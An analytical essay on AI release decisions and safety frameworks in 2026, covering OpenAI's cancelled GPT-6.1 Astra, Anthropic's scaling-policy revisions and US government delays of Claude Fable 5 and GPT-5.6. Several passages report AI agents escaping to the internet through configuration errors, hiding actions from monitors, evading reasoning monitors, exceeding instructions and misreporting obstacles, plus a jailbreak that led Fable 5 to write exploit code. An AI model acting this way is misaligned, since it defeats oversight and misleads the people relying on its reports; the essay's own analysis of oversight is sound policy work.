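OpenAI probably had clearer evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra than in earlier cases. With the flattering GPT-4o update, its only evidence was its expert testers' unease. By September 2026, it had tests for both of the new model's faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so the company could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the model it had just released.

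Such comparisons can be useful even when the tests are unrealistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests made these models look worse than they were, but the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A developer can therefore learn from such a test that one model is worse than another, even if the measured failure rate is wrong.

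OpenAI's explanation did not include test scores, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He still thought the decision was obviously right, and compared the model to a car with brakes that sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

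Public scrutiny must also have made a release less attractive. In the preceding days, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and that it had paused training after another agent got onto the internet. Australia's prime minister had revealed the breach there, and Florida was seeking an injunction against the company. If GPT-6.1 Astra had then taken unauthorised actions in customers' accounts, it would have damaged OpenAI's reputation much more than in a quiet month. Scrutiny therefore raises R, the expected loss of reputation in the inequality for waivers.

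Waiting also cost OpenAI fairly little money. It had launched GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and Gangwar notes that it had added GPT-6 Sol, which it markets for everyday work, and GPT-6 Luna the week before. OpenAI kept improving these models after the cancellation, and on 7 October it published a system card for an update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A delay therefore cost it only the extra sales that GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought. The October date also seems to have been an internal plan, so OpenAI had no launch event to call off.

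I think the kind of fault mattered at least as much. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety risk, and paying customers would have noticed. Few customers would notice that a model had become harder to monitor, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with that weakness. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model whose faults would annoy users, but much weaker evidence that it will do so for dangers users would never see.

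### The restart and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has since resumed both training and releases. The 11-day pause in September began after a research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, even though the company had strengthened its safeguards over the summer. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

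During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these and cut off internet access before it restarted training. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

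On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

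OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra under that name, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The cancelled launch could have fallen on any day in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship. OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

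At least one outside evaluator reported its findings early enough for OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, SecureBio asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

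The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered only if someone got past the filters or had permission to use the model without them. SecureBio received the updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, four days before the release. It had 15 working days in total, fewer than the 20 in the European code, and about five of those were with the launch candidates. That was enough time here because the testers already had a suitable test and OpenAI acted on the first result.

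The results on honesty are more awkward for OpenAI. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes and criticises the company's summary of its tests, which describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

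None of this proves that OpenAI waived its own release standard. GPT-6.2 Astra may be far more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and still slightly less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault that it had rejected in September, when more people were watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", its name for concealing or misrepresenting obstacles. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's score on the same test, outsiders could see whether the company had fixed the model or lowered its standard.

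## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks: rules a company can rewrite

A company can also lower its standard by revising the safety framework that contains it. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. By February 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn the policy's central promise, for reasons that even some of its critics partly accept.

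### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own required safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could substantially help someone obtain or make a biological weapon. If Anthropic's ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

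Anthropic softened this in version 2.0, in October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, could approve faster or simpler measures if these gave the same assurance. Anthropic also widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to press the US government to act. Zhu (2026) compared the two versions in *Silent Revision* and found that Anthropic's published account of the revision did not mention the softer pause wording. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training if a model turned out to need ASL-3 security that was not yet in place.

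Anthropic also promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level required before a model reached it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in his newsletter, Obsolete, that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which he said were still missing.

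Anthropic may have kept its commitment, read literally. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. It had not determined that the model had done so, and the deadline for defining ASL-4 had therefore arguably not arrived. But Anthropic also announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, and outsiders could have checked this more easily if the company had published the tests it promised.

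The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The trust only gives advice, however, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in one situation, and only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Its main promises depend on the circumstances:

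| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has more effective safeguards, at a comparable cost | To make a significant effort to match them |
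| A model reaches the threshold for chemical or biological weapons | To keep at least ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| A model reaches the threshold for high-stakes sabotage | To describe the model's capabilities and how the company monitors it |
| A model reaches the threshold for automated AI research | To pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap |
| A decision to proceed rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what competitors already pose | To have the board and the trust approve the risk report |

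A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and the duty to delay may never apply. The duty also ends when Anthropic stops believing it has a lead, and outsiders can't observe that belief.

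According to its version history, Anthropic (2026) amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in April to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It delayed training its next model that November, nine months after dropping the general promise. The table of contents in version 3.4 of the policy (2026), from July, still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

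### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), attributes the policy's changes to a combination of three problems. First, test results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely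 enough to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Williams and Freund also report an argument that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. A strict rule can therefore distort the test results it depends on, especially when the results are ambiguous and the people interpreting them work for the company that would have to pause or pay for the safeguards.

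Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, because a public promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. But they came to prefer an honest, weaker promise to one that Anthropic would not keep, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models that it uses only internally. They worry, though, that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and that Anthropic still largely grades its own work. They add that if the underlying problem is competition, Anthropic should campaign harder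 for regulation.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite he led, Karnofsky (2026) notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might. He concedes that "it's been easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself. Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years and, as Williams and Freund point out, failed to correct it.

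### Why neither company wants to test alone

The argument about competition has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose companies A and B are each about to launch a model and can either test it fully or release it early. If both test, each earns 5 (all numbers here are invented). A company that releases early while its rival is still testing takes 3 in sales from the rival. Every early release also lowers each company's expected earnings by 2, because an accident would bring lawsuits, lost trust and new restrictions on the whole industry. In each cell, A's result comes first.

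| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A releases early** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 6 by releasing early and 5 by testing. If B releases early, A earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by testing. A is better off releasing early in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore release early and earn 1, when they could have earned 5 each by testing.

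More generally, let g be what a company gains from its rival by going first, and h the harm that each early release does to each company. Releasing early improves a company's own result by g − h, whatever the rival does. The dilemma exists whenever g > h > 0. This holds if the companies have no binding agreement, care only about their own results, and make this choice only once.

Changing any of these assumptions can change the outcome. In the example, testing becomes the better choice for both companies if the expected penalty for releasing early is more than 1. A fine of 20 with a 10% chance of enforcement would be enough, because the expected penalty would be 2. Customers who distrust hurried products reduce g, and liability for accidents raises h.

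Repeated rounds also give companies a reason to keep testing. Suppose each company tests as long as the other does, but releases early in every later round if the other ever releases early. The first to release early gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later round. If a company values each round at a fraction w of the one before, testing is worthwhile when 4w/(1 − w) is at least 1, so w only has to be at least 0.2. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, and both have to believe that later rounds will matter. A safety researcher at a leading company told Obsolete in 2024 that voluntary rules work only until AI gets close to human level, when competitive pressure takes over. In the model, w falls as companies come to believe that the next launch could decide the race.

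The table shows why a company would not want to test alone. Testing alone still reduces harm, though, because when A tests and B does not, each company suffers a harm of 2 instead of 4. Anthropic's case also depends on the premise that falling behind would do more damage later, by letting less careful developers take the lead and leaving Anthropic unable to do safety research. That may be true, but it is a forecast about who would lead and how they would behave, and every company in the race can make the same forecast about its rivals.

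### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI deals with the same problem in section 4.3 of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which lets it lower its safeguards when a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the four conditions: confirmed facts, no meaningful increase in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards that stay more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can easily check only the announcement, since comparing safeguards requires knowing what both companies do internally.

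If two companies both follow the last condition, they can't drag each other down step by step, because the one with weaker safeguards is not allowed to lower them further. The danger comes from a company with no such rule, because OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards stronger than that company's. Repeated adjustments could also weaken the condition about overall risk. If OpenAI treated a 5% increase as not meaningful and made ten such adjustments, each measured against the level set by the previous one, the risk would end up about 63% higher. Measuring every adjustment against the original level would prevent this.

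Anthropic's policy once worked similarly, with strict safeguards that the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Since version 3.0, the company has started with weaker safeguards and promised stricter ones only if competitors adopt them too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic can therefore keep weaker safeguards without taking any action, whereas OpenAI must confirm certain facts and make an announcement before it can weaken its own.

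Zhu's September 2026 collection of frameworks contains no OpenAI version later than April 2025, so the clause was apparently still in place that September. It is unconfirmed whether the rewrite that was under way in August keeps the clause.

### How much companies change and how much they disclose

OpenAI announced the competitor clause in the list of changes it published with the framework. It did not list another change, which weakened its commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. In the new version, outside evaluation was at OpenAI's discretion.

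Zhu measured how common such omissions are. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, 43 texts in all, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what followed from a result. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change and its direction.

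Companies had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they gave the kind of commitment that had changed but not how it had changed, so a reader could not fully identify 64% of the changes from the accounts. Anthropic explained the removal of its pause promise at length, but its account of version 3.0 omitted 27 of that version's 86 material changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

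Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48%. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the 75% to 70%.

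Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Readers could not fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But the accounts omitted weakenings and strengthenings at similar rates, 33% and 30%, so companies are more inclined to describe weakenings vaguely than to omit them.

A serious limitation of the study, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no other person independently coded the changes. He checked his coding with Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies he was studying. Two of the models agreed closely with him about which changes were material, but agreement about whether a company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. When disputed cases were re-examined, the share of changes that went wholly unmentioned fell from 53% to 30%. The larger figure was more stable, falling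 only from 67% to 64%, but it also depends on how finely the documents are divided, and drops to 49% if each section counts as a single unit.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) measures what companies promise in these documents at a given moment. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the same twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. The last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

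| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median | Best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

A company could score 54% by copying what its competitors have already written, so not knowing how to write a better framework doesn't fully explain low scores. The governance results matter most for release decisions. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to release a model. But the median score was zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit, both of which could challenge a release decision.

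These scores rate only the companies' written policies, so a company that ignores a detailed policy can still score well, and one with careful staff can score badly if its policy is vague. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3.0.

### Revising a rule before a decision or to permit one

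The usual defence of these revisions, that rules must change as knowledge does, is largely right. The 2023 policy was based on guesses about models that did not yet exist, and a company that could never correct a mistaken threshold would have good reason to write only vague ones. Some revisions also make a rule stricter or easier to enforce. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

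A company that revises a threshold a year before any model approaches it can consider the threshold on its merits. If a model is ready and the old rule would block its release, the same revision works as a waiver, even if the company gives the same reasons.

In the most recent revision of its safety framework, Meta changed its rule for models at its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and it disclosed this plainly in its list of changes. Outsiders can therefore ask which model the change was for, but the list doesn't include the answer.

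xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a more troubling history. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that xAI released Grok 4 in July, with hacking abilities that exceeded those thresholds, and published a final framework without them in August. xAI did not publicly explain the changes. A draft is not binding, but this order of events is what one would expect if the company had dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them.

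Anthropic's revisions are harder to classify. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means trying to find out what a model can do). That is a good reason, since hurried tests miss things, but a short grace period would have dealt with a three-day delay. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It published a marked-up text and called the change a "minor revision". The change may have been minor, but it narrowed the standard about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it.

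Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a restructuring "before we reach these higher levels". That seems fair for ASL-4 and ASL-5 security, but less clear for automated research, where the old threshold was already close. That threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so it was not avoiding the subject. But two weeks after the statement, Anthropic dropped the obligation in version 3.0 and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

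A company could remove much of the suspicion by applying a weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the revision. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the old security standard. But the company would sometimes have to hold a finished model to a rule it had good reason to think mistaken. It could still release the model, but it would have to announce and defend an exception.

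## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: when the US government changes a release date

A safety framework that a company can rewrite will not reliably hold back a model the company wants to sell, but someone outside the company might. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, then asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from the general public, which delayed the full release by 13 days. At the time, officials were still writing the procedure for such cases that President Trump had ordered on 2 June.

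### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified set of benchmarks for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

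The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government.

Trump's order also states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. However, a later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including export control. Another clause rules out using the order to enforce anything against the government in court, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could complain but could not sue on the basis of the order.

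### Why a maximum also limits the testers

An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the cut to 30 was a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical order in late May.

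The 30-day maximum lets a developer plan for the longest wait, but it restricts testers more because the order sets no minimum. A developer that offers five days is still cooperating within the order's terms. Even the full 30 days contain only 20 to 22 weekdays, roughly what the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. In the detection model used earlier, where testers need eight weeks on average to find a flaw, they would have about a 41% chance of finding it within 30 days and about an 80% chance within 90 days.

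The window also closes on the same day whatever the testers find, so they may have no time to retest a repair, as can happen with a fixed launch date.

The 30-day limit covers only the time before trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit the wait between then and the public release, and GPT-5.6's 13-day wait fell in this period. Testers could use the time to keep working, but officials could also use it to prolong a delay without exceeding the 30-day limit.

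Lawyers at the firm Skadden expected companies to feel some pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that the order doesn't penalize companies for staying out, but that those that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

### Claude Fable 5: three days on the market

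On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* that Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand to find security flaws in Fable 5, and that officials raised no objection when the company announced the launch.

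On 12 June the government applied export controls to both models. Such controls usually restrict what leaves the country, but American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals wherever they were, and that the ban would have covered its own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

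Officials have explained their reasons only in general terms, citing national security and a fear that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. Bove also relays a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

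Anthropic said in its defence that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If this is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not deny them this ability.

This comparison is sensible because a bypass is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what attackers can already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was trying to make Fable 5 available again, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials also had to consider what else the bypass might let users do. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards. The joint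 review of the evidence took about two weeks, so officials could hardly have known on 12 June that the bypass was minor. That is a fair defence of a brief emergency halt, but a weaker one of keeping Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, especially if the comparison with other models could have been done in the first few.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary users lost some useful help.

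The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old ones too, their view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to impose the controls. The department may have had other information, or it may have changed its mind because of the tests, but the public record doesn't show which.

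The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, but no other developer could test its own model against that description.

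Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation, but a government that can halt a product is well placed to obtain promises that go well beyond fixing the fault.

### GPT-5.6: a request that OpenAI accepted

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked for a limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Decoder reports that the request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies agreed.

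OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to a small group of partners, whom it did not name. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told the government about their participation, but Altman wrote in an internal memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Bloomberg reported the same arrangement, according to The Next Web (2026). Altman wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers" (TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*).

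OpenAI did not object to releasing the model in stages. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found bugs in the browser projects Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. OpenAI rated it below Critical because it had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also said that tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it disputed the government's part in deciding who got access first and for how long. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wide release but said it should not become "the long-term default".

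OpenAI consented under some pressure. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had lost all the users of a model that it had reportedly refused to withdraw when asked. In the inequality for waivers, that episode raised both the penalty and the chance of enforcement for any company that ignored a request. OpenAI, by contrast, kept some customers during its delay.

GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, after CAISI ran additional tests and the Commerce Department approved the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, which cites Axios. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there had been no green light, approval or clearance, because a developer doesn't need one. OpenAI was legally free to launch, but it waited until the government was satisfied.

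Altman described weeks of "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Some of the changes OpenAI made during the talks may have made the model safer. Outsiders would need a list of the changes, and test results from before and after them, to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

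| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How the government intervened | Export-control directive | Request to the developer |
| When it intervened | Three days after the public launch | Before the public launch |
| Delay for ordinary users | 19 days | 13 days from the start of the preview |
| Who had access during the delay | Nobody (approved US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June) | Partners, reportedly approved one by one |
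| Known change to the safeguards | A new classifier | "Many changes", according to Altman |
| Published condition for ending the delay | None | None |

Both episodes show that the government can change a release date within days, without a new law or written requirements for releasing a model. It is much less clear whether the delays prevented any harm. No public evidence shows that anyone used the Fable 5 bypass in an attack, or that the extra tests of GPT-5.6 found a serious fault.

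### A finished framework that stayed secret

The agencies' deadline was 1 August. On 3 August an administration official confirmed that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it by 10 September, and it still appears to be unpublished.

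Developers have still been giving the government early access. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google did so voluntarily with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September and at first released only to vetted cybersecurity experts. This resembles the sequence in Trump's order, but outsiders can't tell whether Google followed the unpublished framework or a separate arrangement.

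The government's review can also reduce the time that other testers get if a company keeps its launch date. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

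The institute did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, but it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In October a British minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The policy therefore seems to have delayed or narrowed Britain's access without ending it.

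### The security case for a power to delay

A government may know things that a developer does not, such as which hospitals or power companies run a vulnerable program and which foreign groups are looking for one. It can also use a delay to protect those hospitals and power companies. The June order required agencies to form a clearinghouse with companies to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. Delaying the public release can extend the "defender's window" that OpenAI described, but this helps only while someone is using the time to make repairs.

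Government action could also solve the problem that each company fears being the only one to delay a release for testing, provided that every developer has to wait under the same conditions. The June interventions did not meet that condition. Anthropic's most capable models were offline while its competitors kept selling theirs, and the government intervened with OpenAI later, under different terms. Anthropic now wants the rules set in strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September covers companies' internal controls and auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so it does not provide those rules.

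### Secrecy, favouritism and delay for defenders

It is reasonable for the government to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn what the government worries about. But it could publish its procedure, including who makes the decision, how long each stage lasts and whether a developer can appeal, without revealing the tests.

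Keeping the review framework secret also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company that has never seen the rules can't build the review into its schedule. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for the framework to be published.

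The choice of trusted partners creates another opening for favouritism because, as Mondaq notes, the order contains no criteria for it. Suppose two security companies compete for the same clients and only one gets a new model a month early. The official who approved the early access has affected their competition, perhaps without intending to.

Anthropic's case also raised the suspicion that the government was punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and The Decoder considers the tension a likely factor in the Fable 5 order. No public evidence proves that it was, and the government's intervention against OpenAI two weeks later suggests a broader concern about hacking. But when officials give so few reasons, they can't easily show that they would have treated another company the same way.

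Staffing is a problem too. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will influence its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it money and attention. If several companies submit models in the same month, a centre this small would have to test each one less thoroughly or make some wait.

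OpenAI's complaint that delays keep the best tools from defenders has some merit, although a few partners did get GPT-5.6 during the preview. The Fable 5 order is a clearer example because it also covered Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had given to selected organisations for defensive work, and those organisations lost access for two weeks. A directive limited to Fable 5 would have dealt with the reported bypass and let American defenders keep using Mythos 5.

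### What a standard for resuming could contain

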